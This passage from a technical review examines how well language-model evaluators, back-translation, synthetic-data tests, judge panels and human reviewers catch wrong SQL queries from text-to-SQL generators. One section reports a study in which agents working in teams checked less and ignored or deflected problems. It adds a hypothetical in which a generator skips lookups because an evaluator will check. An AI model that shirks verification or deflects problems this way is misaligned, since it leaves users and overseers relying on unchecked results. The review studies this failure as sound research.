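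Review clearly helped in Khosravi Kazazi and colleagues' system for geographic databases, but the published gains are net figures. The 34 additional correct queries on the general benchmark could mean that review fixed 34 and broke none, or that it fixed 50 and broke 16. A team deciding whether to let a reviewer rewrite queries needs to know which.

In that study, the reviewer corrected a query for the area of the Everglades. The generator had searched for a region with exactly that name, so the reviewer allowed longer names, such as "Everglades National Park", and added up all the matching areas. But it missed an error in another case, where the question asked for the total area of all census block groups that touch more than one census tract and the final query listed each block group's area separately. The reviewer sees at most ten rows of a result, and ten plausible areas give little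 hint that the user wanted one total.

### What "accepted" tells the next agent

The same word can stand for very different amounts of checking.

| System | What happened before acceptance | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | A model read the question, the SQL and the schema | Everything that only running the query would reveal |
| MAC-SQL's Refiner | The query ran and returned something | The meaning of the query |
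| Geographic system | A model also read up to ten rows of the result | The rest of the result, missing totals |
| Telecom pipeline, before its final judge | Queries from at least two of three models returned the same rows, or a debate settled the matter | A misreading that the models share |

An agent that receives only the verdict cannot tell these cases apart. If its job is to write a summary or draw a chart, it has little reason to check the query again, and a fluent summary may make the number look better supported than it is.

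*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language-model agents for research in economic theory, warns that when a verifier fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made didn't work, not that the claim is correct. A flawed step would pass if the proposer and the verifier made the same mistake, and so would a false claim that a simulation confirmed on the only random seed tried. In a query pipeline, checking ten rows from one database is a similarly weak test.

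Errors also accumulate when later work combines several results. Suppose an analyst's report relies on four accepted queries, each with a 76.6% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all four are right 34% of the time. If the errors share a cause, such as a misunderstood definition of revenue, fewer reports contain an error, but those that do tend to contain several.

An agent that runs queries before approving its own answer can still be wrong most of the time. In *Agentic SPARQL* (Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), agents explored a set of SPARQL databases, ran and refined queries, and submitted a final one. With GPT-5.2, the agent tried about nine queries per question and 97% to 98% of them ran, but only 42% to 45% of the final results were right.

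The task was unusually hard because the researchers had split each dataset across several databases, so a query could run without errors and return only part of the answer. If a user asks how many ships an enemy captured, and the records are spread over five databases, a query that covers four of them returns a believable number that is too low. The limit of ten turns per question may also have forced some agents to stop early.

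### When every agent leaves the checking to another

When agents divide the work, each may check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams acted less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a shared goal to the others. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often.

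Naming one agent as safety lead reliably closed the gap, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Adding a group chat or having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close it. The first two measures make clear who must do what, whereas mutual review adds another agent that can act as if another agent has already checked the work.

The study measured safety rather than query correctness, but the same gap could easily occur in a query pipeline. Suppose a generator filters on `status = 2` because the value looks reasonable, and leaves any error for the evaluator to catch. The evaluator accepts the value because a number that specific looks like the result of a lookup, so neither agent checks what 2 means. A pipeline could instead make one agent responsible for confirming every stored value and join, and have it pass on a list of what it confirmed and how.

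Researchers could easily test for this effect by giving the same generator the same questions in two runs and telling it in only one of them that an evaluator will check its work. If the generator looks up fewer values or makes more mistakes in that run, part of the evaluator's benefit is lost before the evaluator has judged anything.

### Accepted queries as examples and training data

Some systems also reuse accepted queries. A system by Khosravi Kazazi and colleagues stores past questions, queries, results and user feedback, and retrieves similar cases when it receives a new question. In one example, a query misused a distance function and failed with an error. The system stored the failure and used the function correctly the next time.

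A memory of past queries works well for mistakes that are easy to notice. But a wrong query that ran, passed review and drew no complaint would look like a success in that memory, and the generator could copy its faulty join into later answers. An evaluator that consults the memory might then find a precedent for the mistake.

The telecom pipeline in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* can pass on an error in even more ways, because it supplies both test questions and training examples. If a question is paired with the wrong query, a model that answers it correctly in a test is marked wrong, and a model trained on the pair learns the error.

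The labels are easy to misread. Of 1,598 question–query pairs, 1,482 count as "accepted" because they passed consensus and debate. The final judge and the researchers then labelled 170 of those pairs unfaithful to the question, so anyone who filters the data by "accepted" alone keeps all 170.

False rejections can also distort training data. The pipeline's original judge often treated the income codes E and z as invalid, so a collection it filtered would contain few correct examples that use them. A model trained on that collection might learn to leave out customers with those codes.

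Filtering is least reliable on the questions where a model most needs good examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows mathematically that as a generator becomes less likely to write a correct query, a larger share of the accepted queries are wrong. With direct critique as the filter and a 10% chance of a correct query, that share is the 88% calculated above for hard questions. Generating candidates until every hard question has an accepted query adds these mostly wrong queries to the training set.

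Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models paired with faulty evaluators cannot produce training data good enough for a competitive model, though they did not test this. Zhu and Choi's success with corrected training data is consistent with that suspicion.

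## Checks that add new evidence

An evaluator that rereads the same question, query and schema gets no new evidence. Other checks give it something new to compare with the question, such as a description of what the query computes or the query's result on data where the right answer is known. Alrashed and colleagues tested one check of each kind on the queries from their direct-critique experiment, again using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

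### Translating the query back into a question

Back-translation has three steps:

1. A model receives the SQL and the schema, but not the user's question, and writes the question that the query answers.
2. A second model call compares this question with the user's and scores the match from 1 to 5.
3. The system accepts the query if the score is 4 or 5.

The query that lists students with friends instead of those without should translate back to "Which students have friends?", making the difference from the original question easy to see.

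This check only works if the back-translation is literal. The Jesenik query could become "How many women have a client number that matches an account number at the Jesenik branch?", which exposes the faulty join. But the table and column names could also lead the translator to write "How many female clients have an account at the Jesenik branch?", which hides it. Alrashed and colleagues argue that an independent translation is unlikely to cancel out an error in this way. But their check accepted 65.8% of the wrong queries and rejected 15.8% of the correct ones. Either the translations or the comparisons often missed the errors in the wrong queries.

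### Running the query on invented data

The synthetic-data check works more like a unit test in programming:

1. From the question and the schema, a model invents a few rows of data and the answer that the question should have on those rows.
2. The database program runs the generator's query on the invented rows.
3. The system accepts the query if its result matches the expected answer.

For example, a user asks how many patients visited a clinic in May, and the model invents this table:

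| `visit_id` | `patient_id` | `month` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | May |
| 2 | 501 | May |
| 3 | 502 | May |
| 4 | 503 | June |

Two patients came in May, so the expected answer is 2. Three possible queries give these results:

| Query | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(patient_id) FROM visits WHERE month = 'May'` | 3 | reject |
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM visits` | 3 | reject |
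| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM visits WHERE month = 'May'` | 2 | accept |

Patient 501's repeat visit exposes the missing `DISTINCT`, and the visit in June exposes the missing filter. The check can only catch a mistake if some row makes it visible, so `COUNT(patient_id)` would have passed if the model had not invented a repeat visit.

Alrashed and colleagues assume that a model finds it much easier to build a small example with a clear answer than to write flawless SQL. They use invented rows because a real database is often too large for a prompt, and a random sample of it may contain nothing relevant. Inventing the rows also makes it possible to include awkward cases on purpose, such as zeros, duplicates and missing values.

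The model can choose an answer and then build data to fit it, or invent data and then work out the answer. Choosing the answer first gave a FAR of 59.5% and an FRR of 16.9%. Starting with the data was slightly more lenient, with a FAR of 61.8% and an FRR of 15.8%.

### Accuracy and cost

| | Direct critique | Back-translation | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 78% | 66% | 60% |
| FRR | 6% | 16% | 17% |
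| J, all queries | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| J on BIRD | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| J on Spider | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| J on KaggleDBQA | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Model calls | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Seconds per query | 8 | 41 | 51 |

Back-translation accepts fewer wrong queries than direct critique, but mostly because it is stricter. It distinguishes right from wrong queries better than direct critique only on Spider. On BIRD the two methods are about equal, and on KaggleDBQA, the smallest of the three benchmarks, back-translation hardly distinguishes right from wrong queries at all. The synthetic-data check does better than direct critique on all three benchmarks. With the correction for faulty reference queries described earlier, its FAR improves to about 41% and its FRR to about 4%.

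Adding worked examples to the prompts made both checks more lenient. For back-translation, the FAR rose to 71.5% and the FRR fell to 12.7%, which lowered J from 0.18 to 0.16. For the synthetic-data check with the answer chosen first, the FRR fell to 15.4% and the FAR barely changed, so J rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The examples also more than doubled the text that back-translation had to process.

Running one check after the other takes over 90 seconds. Neither depends on the other's output, so a system could run them at the same time in about 51 seconds. Even without worked examples, the two together would process about 20 times as much text as direct critique.

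### When invented data misleads

Alrashed and colleagues reviewed the rejected reference queries by hand and also found faults in the tests. Some expected answers contained an identifier instead of the requested name. One table of superheroes recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average height. In the KaggleDBQA sample, seven of the nine unjustified rejections occurred because the expected answer included unrequested columns. A clearer prompt could prevent many of these rejections.

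False acceptances are harder to prevent. The researchers note that the check may not cover boundary values or missing data, and that building a database with every edge case would take too long while a user waits.

Even ordinary invented data can hide a mistake. Suppose the model numbers three Jesenik clients 1, 2 and 3, gives them accounts 1, 2 and 3 in the same order, and places each account in its owner's district. The faulty join then pairs every client with the right account and returns the correct count. If the accounts were numbered 71, 72 and 73, the same join would match no rows.

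Invented data also can't supply facts about the real data. If no documentation explains that `status = 2` means a completed sale, the model has to guess which code to use in its invented table, and it may make the same wrong guess as the generator. If the question is ambiguous, the model bases the expected answer on its own reading of the question.

### Whether the checks fail together

A system can require several checks to accept a query before it returns the result.

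| Checks that must all accept | FAR | FRR | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 78% | 6% | 76.4% |
| Back-translation | 66% | 16% | 76.8% |
| Synthetic data | 60% | 17% | 79.5% |
| Direct critique, back-translation | 60% | 17% | 78.7% |
| Direct critique, synthetic data | 46% | 25% | 81.1% |
| Back-translation, synthetic data | 40% | 31% | 82.1% |
| All three | 36% | 33% | 83.1% |

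Adding back-translation to direct critique raises the share of accepted queries that are correct by 2.3 percentage points. Adding the synthetic-data check instead raises it by 4.7 points.

If two checks made their mistakes independently, the share of wrong queries that both accept would be the product of their FARs. For direct critique and back-translation, that product is 0.775 × 0.658, or 51%, but both accept 60% of wrong queries. For direct critique and the synthetic-data check, the product and the observed share are both 46%. This suggests that the two checks that read text tend to miss the same errors, while running the query adds new information. The comparison is this report's own, calculated from the rates published by Alrashed and colleagues.

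However, the published rates for single checks and for combinations can't all describe the same set of verdicts. Direct critique rejects 6.2% of right queries and the synthetic-data check rejects 16.9%, so at most 23.1% can fail at least one of them, yet the published figure is 25.0%. The combination figures do agree with one another, and they are enough to recover the single rates, because for any two checks A and B

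```text
P(both accept) + P(at least one accepts) = P(A accepts) + P(B accepts)
```

Solving this for the three pairs gives FARs of about 78% for direct critique, 71% for back-translation and 54% for the synthetic-data check.

Mislabelled queries also distort the comparison. Roughly a third of the queries labelled wrong seem to be right, and all three checks tend to accept those. The checks would therefore accept some of the same queries even if they never shared a mistake. The next table gives three estimates of how many "wrong" queries both checks in each pair should accept if their errors are independent.

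| Pair | Published single rates | Recovered rates | Recovered rates, allowing for mislabelling | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique, back-translation | 51% | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Direct critique, synthetic data | 46% | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| Back-translation, synthetic data | 39% | 38% | 41% | 40% |

In all three versions, the two text-reading checks, direct critique and back-translation, accept the same wrong queries more often than they would if their errors were independent. The pairs that include the synthetic-data check are close to independent in the version that allows for mislabelling. Without that adjustment, direct critique overlaps with the synthetic-data check almost as much as with back-translation. The case for shared blind spots therefore depends on a rough estimate of the mislabelling, and the differences are only a few points.

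Alrashed and colleagues conclude from false rejections that back-translation and the synthetic-data check err almost independently. If their errors were independent, both checks would reject the same correct query 2.7% of the time. The paper's text reports an observed share mostly below 1%, but its table of combinations gives 4.0%, which would mean the errors overlap slightly. Faulty reference queries could explain that overlap, because they are labeled correct but both checks should reject them.

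### Combining weak signals without labels

SQLens, the system by Gong and colleagues, combines many checks that each take little compute instead of running one test that takes a lot. Nine use the database, such as the checks for empty filters and unsupported joins described earlier. Five come from a single language model call that looks for problems such as a contradiction between the query and the supplied hints.

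Each signal is unreliable by itself, and a company seldom has labelled queries for measuring how reliable each one is. SQLens therefore uses a technique called weak supervision. It adds three rules that mark a query as correct when no signal fires, when no database signal fires, or when no language-model signal fires. A statistical model then estimates the reliability of each signal and rule from how often they agree, and gives each query a probability of being wrong. Finally, SQLens trains a classifier on these probabilities.

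A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three checks judge every query, make independent mistakes, and are equally accurate on right and wrong queries. Let *c*₁₂ be the share of queries on which checks 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree, and let *a*₁ be check 1's share of correct verdicts minus its share of incorrect ones. Then

```text
a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)
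```

If checks 1 and 2 agree on 74% of queries, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives check 1 an *a* of 0.8, which means it is right 90% of the time, assuming the checks do better than chance. The calculation requires no labeled queries. But if two checks tend to miss the same errors, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are, so SQLens's model also estimates which signals are correlated.

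The table compares SQLens with a single yes-or-no answer from the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on BIRD queries. The last column is for a version of SQLens trained on correct labels. The FRR and J values are estimated from the published precision and recall.

| Queries from | Yes-or-no answer: FAR | J | SQLens: FAR | FRR | J | J with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 90% | 0.05 | 51% | 24% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
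| MAC-SQL | 92% | 0.05 | 55% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CHESS | 84% | 0.08 | 55% | 19% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| DIN-SQL | 57% | 0.33 | 24% | 26% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

SQLens catches far more errors than the yes-or-no answer. Training it on correct labels made it stricter about what counts as an error but not clearly better at telling right queries from wrong ones, which is encouraging for teams without labelled data. Shukla and colleagues, by contrast, train TraceSQL on labels that require a reference query for every training example.

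Part of the gain comes from rejecting suspicious queries more readily. On three of the four systems, SQLens's score ranked a right query above a wrong one 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 64% to 65% for Claude's confidence score. A stricter threshold on the confidence score might therefore have caught a similar share of errors. SQLens ranked queries clearly better only for DIN-SQL (81% against 73%), whose errors were often crude.

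The SQLens repairs described earlier raised accuracy on BIRD by 1.8 to 20.5 points, depending on the system. Gong and colleagues intend SQLens for checking queries offline, because collecting the signals and repairing queries step by step may take too long for a waiting user.

### Small pieces of the real database

Another way to test a query is to run it on a few rows chosen from the real database. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026) describes a system that does this when two candidate queries return different results. The system traces which rows produced each result and picks a handful on which the results still differ. A language model then answers the user's question from those rows alone, and the system selects the query whose result matches the model's answer.

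In one example, the user wants the average loan to male borrowers. One candidate query correctly links clients to loans through their accounts. The other matches loan numbers with the numbers of unrelated records, much like the Jesenik join. The system finds two clients and two loans for which the correct query returns 94,488 and the faulty one returns 76,944. The model follows the account link and answers 94,488.

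Real rows also show how the database stores its values, which invented rows cannot. Another pair of queries differs only in whether a region is spelled `East Bohemia` or `east Bohemia`. A model inventing data might use either spelling, but the real table contains only `east Bohemia`.

The main weakness is that the model can misread the rows. When asked which women had both a loan and a credit card, Qwen3-Coder-30B sometimes listed two women although the tables showed a card for only one. It did this in 23% or 35% of runs, depending on the table format. Kikot and colleagues therefore ask the model three times and take the majority answer. If the runs are independent, that lowers the error rates only to about 13% and 28%. A stronger model may do better, but these results cast some doubt on the assumption that small tables are easy for models to read. The synthetic-data check also depends on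 that assumption.

The method beat the alternatives when there were only two or three candidates. With larger pools, it did about as well as self-consistency and worse than the selector in DeepEye-SQL, another text-to-SQL system. It also needs candidates that disagree, so it can't check a single query or catch a mistake that all the candidates share.

### Generated test databases

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates whole test databases from a question and a schema. One model selects the relevant tables and columns, another fills them with rows, and a critic requests up to three revisions. When queries had to match the reference query on both the original and the generated database, the accuracy of five systems on BIRD fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. CSC-SQL, for example, fell from 71.1% to 62.0% in the hardest version.

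SynSQL can build the data without the reference query but needs that query to produce the expected result. In a live pipeline, a model would have to work out that result instead, as in the synthetic-data check.

Its failures also show how hard it is to invent suitable data. In a sample of 500 BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing on 84 of the generated databases. In 40 cases the database lacked a table or column that the query used. In the other 44 the values did not match, for example when the database contained `owner` and the query looked for `OWNER`. The researchers blame 17 of those 44 on unclear questions or inconsistent reference queries. A live check built on such data could reject a correct query because of a spelling difference.

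Habibollah and Rafiei propose testing queries on generated databases while users wait, perhaps by checking for consistent behaviour across several of them. They leave this to future work.

### Formal equivalence checkers

SpotIt, by Klopfenstein and colleagues, translates two queries into a logical formula in which the database's contents are unknown, then uses a solver rather than a language model to search for contents that make the results differ. For example, if one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, a table with a single row whose `id` is 2 shows the difference, because only the first query returns that row.

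SpotIt considers at most five rows per table to keep the search finite. If it finds no difference, the queries are equivalent on databases up to that size but may differ on larger ones. In practice the limit matters little, because going beyond three rows revealed few further differences.

SpotIt lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems on BIRD by about 10 to 14 points. When it found a database on which two queries returned different results, it usually did so in a few seconds. It could handle 94% to 97% of the BIRD query pairs it received but only 51% to 61% of those from Spider 2.0, where many queries use functions it does not support.

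Like SynSQL, SpotIt compares a generated query with a reference query, which a live pipeline lacks. Zeng and colleagues use language models to judge whether two queries are equivalent, which also requires a reference query. The reference must also be correct. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that returned the same results as the reference on BIRD's data but different results on some other database. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases and the question was ambiguous in 3, so only 2 were real errors by the systems.

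*VeriPIE* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference because it compares candidate queries with one another. For example, to find accounts without a payment, one candidate might use `NOT IN` and another `NOT EXISTS`. Both return the same accounts unless the table contains a payment with a missing account number, in which case the `NOT IN` query can leave out accounts it should list. The checker can find such a case, but this doesn't show which query the user wanted.

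Voting on results reached 71.3% accuracy on Spider. Adding the checker's evidence raised accuracy to 72.1% with the same candidates, a gain of eight questions out of 1,034 in a single run. The whole system took about 40 seconds per question, while DIN-SQL reached 71.9% in 12 seconds per question with the same language model.

Kikot and colleagues argue that databases built from scratch do not help choose between candidates, because they do not follow the unwritten rules of the real data. For example, a solver might distinguish two queries by inventing a patient with no name, although the hospital records a name for everyone. The gain in VeriPIE is too small to settle the point, especially because Spider's scoring uses several test databases and so favors queries that also work on unusual data.

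A company can supply part of the missing reference in advance. Zhu and colleagues test queries against approved, executable definitions of business figures. One definition of revenue, for instance, can serve every question about revenue, so nobody has to write a reference query for each. The check does not show whether the query selected the customers and dates that the user meant. The researchers also caution that using a solver does not turn a limited set of tests into a general guarantee.

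## Panels of evaluators, abstention and human review

Even the strictest combination of checks in Alrashed and colleagues' experiment accepted about 36% of the queries labelled wrong. To reduce wrong answers further, a team can have several models judge each query, let the system decline to answer, or send doubtful queries to people.

### Juries that must agree

Ullah and Serwadda tested panels that accept a query only if every member accepts it. They first had 15 open models each write one query for each of 82 questions about an online shop. The questions required anything from simple lookups to nested subqueries. They then used the six most accurate models as judges and those six models' 492 queries as test cases.

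The researchers labeled each query by running it and the reference query on ten databases with the same tables but different data. They counted the query as correct only if the results matched on all ten, so a wrong query could seldom pass by coincidence. Each judge saw the question, the schema and the SQL, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers used these answers to work out the verdicts of all 63 possible panels of one to six judges.

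The best single judges, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had a J just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three judges did only slightly better, accepting a little under 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones.

This trade follows from the rule, because each new judge adds a possible veto, which can only lower the FAR and raise the FRR. The FAR falls faster when the judges make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, two judges that each accept 60% of wrong queries would both accept 36% of them, and three would all accept 22%. The best pairs and triples stayed much closer to 60%, which suggests that good judges tend to accept the same wrong queries.

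A panel's membership mattered as well as its size. Panels with both gpt-oss models were often near the top, while those with Gemma 3 27B or CodeLlama 34B were more often near the bottom. Performance also depended on which model generated the queries. gpt-oss-120b judged CodeLlama's queries far better than its pooled J suggests, so it probably did worse on some other models' queries. Ullah and Serwadda therefore advise teams to test a panel on the generator they use.

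### How many votes a panel really has

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel. The task was not SQL. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

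```text
effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]
```

Nine judges with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings. A team would need labelled examples to identify the best judge in advance.

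By the same formula, the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested amount to about 1.4 independent judges, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the panel of three leading models was more accurate, at 93.3%, so adding judges that make different mistakes is useful only if they do not make too many.

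### Adding a weak judge to a strong one

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* shows what can happen when one judge is much worse than the others. The researchers combined judges on the 234 contested telecom queries, where gpt-4o-mini had rejected most of the correct queries. The three strong judges in the table are gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7.

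| Judges | Rule | Kappa | Decided without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | its own verdict | 0.63 | 100% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-4o-mini | reject if both reject | 0.57 | 100% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-4o-mini | reject if either rejects | 0.07 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own verdict | 0.72 | 100% |
| Three strong judges | majority | 0.73 | 100% |
| Three strong judges | unanimous, otherwise a person decides | 0.79 | 90% |
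| Three strong judges, gpt-4o-mini | unanimous, otherwise a person decides | 0.83 | 29% |

Ullah and Serwadda also used the "reject if either rejects" rule. It fails here because gpt-4o-mini rejects most of the correct queries. The other way of combining the two judges also lowered kappa, from 0.63 to 0.57, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4o-mini gave different verdicts on 154 queries, of which gpt-5.4-mini was right on 142 and gpt-4o-mini on 12. Part of that gap comes from the sample, which the researchers drew mainly from queries that gpt-4o-mini had rejected. gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, with a split of 12 to 7.

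The researchers derive from this a two-part test for adding a judge to a panel. On a labelled sample from the team's own database, the judge's kappa should be clearly above zero, allowing for sampling error. When the judge disagrees with the other members, each side should be right some of the time. If one side is right in nearly all the disagreements, the other judge mostly adds noise.

Whether a judge meets the first condition can depend on the sample. gpt-4o-mini fails it on the contested queries, with a kappa of 0.04, but meets it on the 200 further queries, with a kappa of 0.42. The second condition covers only cases where the judges differ, so it can't detect errors that they share. Two judges could split their few disagreements evenly and still accept the same wrong queries. A team should also count how many wrong queries the new judge rejects that all the existing panel members accept.

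### Why declining to decide raises the score

The telecom pipeline uses unanimity differently from Ullah and Serwadda's rule. It accepts a query if all three judges accept it, rejects it if all three reject it, and sends the rest, about 24 of the 234 queries, to a person. Kappa rises from 0.73 under majority voting to 0.79, but the 0.79 excludes the queries sent to a person.

Suppose a panel of judges evaluates 100 queries and the majority verdict is right on 92. The judges agree on 90 queries and are right on 86 of them. They split on the other ten, and the majority is right on six. If the system decides only the 90 queries on which the judges agree, its accuracy rises from 92% to 95.6%. No verdict has changed, so the gain comes entirely from leaving out the ten queries on which the majority is unreliable.

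Any overall improvement depends on the person who reviews those ten. If that person judges all ten correctly, 96 of the 100 final verdicts are right. If they judge only six correctly, the total is still 92, and the review has added cost without improving accuracy.

The researchers put the cost of running three strong judges at $31 per 1,000 queries, $30 of it for Claude Opus. Roughly 100 queries go to a person, and the researchers assume that person reviews about three per minute. Twenty seconds seems short for a query on which three strong models disagreed. At five minutes each, the 100 queries would take more than eight hours.

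Adding gpt-4o-mini as a fourth judge would send 71% of the contested queries to people. In that arrangement, a weak judge mainly creates work.

### When silence is better than an answer

A system without a reviewer can simply abstain. Alrashed and colleagues score such systems with a measure from TrustSQL. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *X* points, and an abstention scores zero. The average score per question is

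```text
score = coverage × [precision − X × (1 − precision)]
```

The table gives scores per 100 questions for some of the combinations they tested.

| Return the query if | Coverage | Precision | Score, *X* = 1 | Score, *X* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 100% | 73.0% | 45.9 | 18.9 |
| direct critique or synthetic data accepts | 94.2% | 75.4% | **47.9** | 24.7 |
| direct critique accepts | 89.5% | 76.4% | 47.3 | 26.2 |
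| direct critique and synthetic data accept | 67.5% | 81.1% | 42.0 | **29.2** |
| all three checks accept | 59.2% | 83.1% | 39.2 | **29.2** |

With all three checks, the system answers about 59 questions in 100, 49 correctly and 10 wrongly. It scores 49 − 10 = 39 if a wrong answer cancels one right answer, and 49 − 20 = 29 if it cancels two. Under the smaller penalty, a lenient rule that needs only one of two checks to accept scores best. Under the larger penalty, two strict rules tie for first.

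Using all three checks instead of direct critique alone withholds another 19 right answers and 11 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 63% of these extra answers are right. A group of answers is worth returning only if the share that is right exceeds *X*/(1 + *X*), which is 50% when *X* is 1 and 67% when *X* is 2. Withholding the extra answers therefore hurts when *X* is 1 and helps slightly when *X* is 2.

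Alrashed and colleagues suggest an *X* of 10 as an example of a high-stakes setting. The threshold is then 91%, which none of their combinations reaches, so by this measure all of them would do worse than a system that never answers. Even with all three checks, answering is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than about 4.9 times the reward for a right one. Faulty reference queries probably make the measured precision too low, so the true limit may be higher.

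The measure also has no penalty for abstaining, although somebody may then have to rephrase the question or write the query by hand. If each abstention deducts a quarter of a point and *X* is 2, direct critique alone scores best, at about 23.5, while all three checks together score 19. A team therefore needs to estimate both penalties before it chooses a rule. Alrashed and colleagues recommend publishing coverage and precision separately, so that each team can apply its own penalties.

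### How well people catch these errors

Studies of people working with generated SQL give little reason to treat human review as a reliable final check. None directly measures the human FAR on the near misses that a strong generator produces.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote their queries by hand. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL and the user could read, edit and run it before submitting an answer. The tool users worked about 31% faster but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote queries by hand. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Excluding one participant, for whom the tool kept timing out, also raises the tool users' accuracy to 50%.

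In the group with the tool, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten users submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams and returned 39 instead of 21, even though the SQL was on their screens.

Participants' expressions of satisfaction were a poor guide to correctness. In the recordings clear enough to analyse, participants with the tool were right on 57% of the tasks where they expressed satisfaction and 38% of those where they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For participants who wrote SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. The researchers did not record the tool's first version of each query, so we cannot tell how many errors users caught before submitting.

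Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, made the task easier in one respect by telling participants that the query was wrong. Sixteen people, half of them beginners, tried to repair difficult queries within 20 minutes each. They finished 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of the 37 repairs were right. The other 13 submitted queries were still wrong, although participants knew the originals had a fault.

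Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the query and 1.3 minutes verifying a repair, and 29% of attempts never reached verification. Most traced the SQL clause by clause and ran it to see whether the output looked right. Only three compared individual rows with the question. Two said that with more time they would have built a small test database, an approach similar to the synthetic-data check.

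Participants could use ChatGPT for most tasks, and they got 23 of those 43 attempts right. GPT-5.4, from the same family of models, repaired 90% to 100% of the queries when the researchers prompted it directly. Time limits and the participants' prompts both explain some of the difference. More than half of their prompts about SQL included neither the task description nor the schema, sometimes because the participant wanted only a hint.

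Tools that explain generated SQL have had mixed results. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested several ways of helping people repair generated queries, but none significantly improved accuracy in an experiment with 26 participants. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite better results for SQLucid, which links each part of an explanation to the SQL and lets users edit it. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two older tools.

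Expert reviewers with more time also miss many faults. For BIRD, two annotators worked separately on each question before an expert review. SQL experts from the Arcwise team later audited the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and found 161 faulty items. Jin, Zhu and colleagues combined that list with their AI agent's findings and further manual checks, bringing the total to 263. The Arcwise experts had missed at least 102 items, or 39% of the total, though they may have used a narrower definition of a fault.

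The agent was not reliable alone either. It raised 46 objections that people judged unfounded and missed 23 of the 161 items that Arcwise had found. It was good at finding suspicious items by querying the data, but people were needed to decide which objections were valid. A reviewer in a query pipeline could likewise start from test queries and their results instead of a verdict alone.

### Labelling a local sample

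Every choice in this section depends on error rates that vary with the database, the generator and the prompt. To measure them, a team needs a human-labelled set of its own queries, drawn from two places.

A random sample shows how the evaluator performs on ordinary traffic, but it contains few wrong queries. If 10% of queries are wrong, a random sample of 200 includes only about 20 wrong ones, and a measured FAR of 35% could be off by about 20 percentage points either way. Reviewing contested queries, those that an evaluator rejected or that judges disagreed on, finds more errors for the same effort. But the results misrepresent performance on ordinary traffic unless the team weights them.

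Suppose that an evaluator accepts 900 of 1,000 queries and rejects 100, and that people label 100 from each group.

| Verdict | Queries | Labelled | Wrong among labelled | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Rejected | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |

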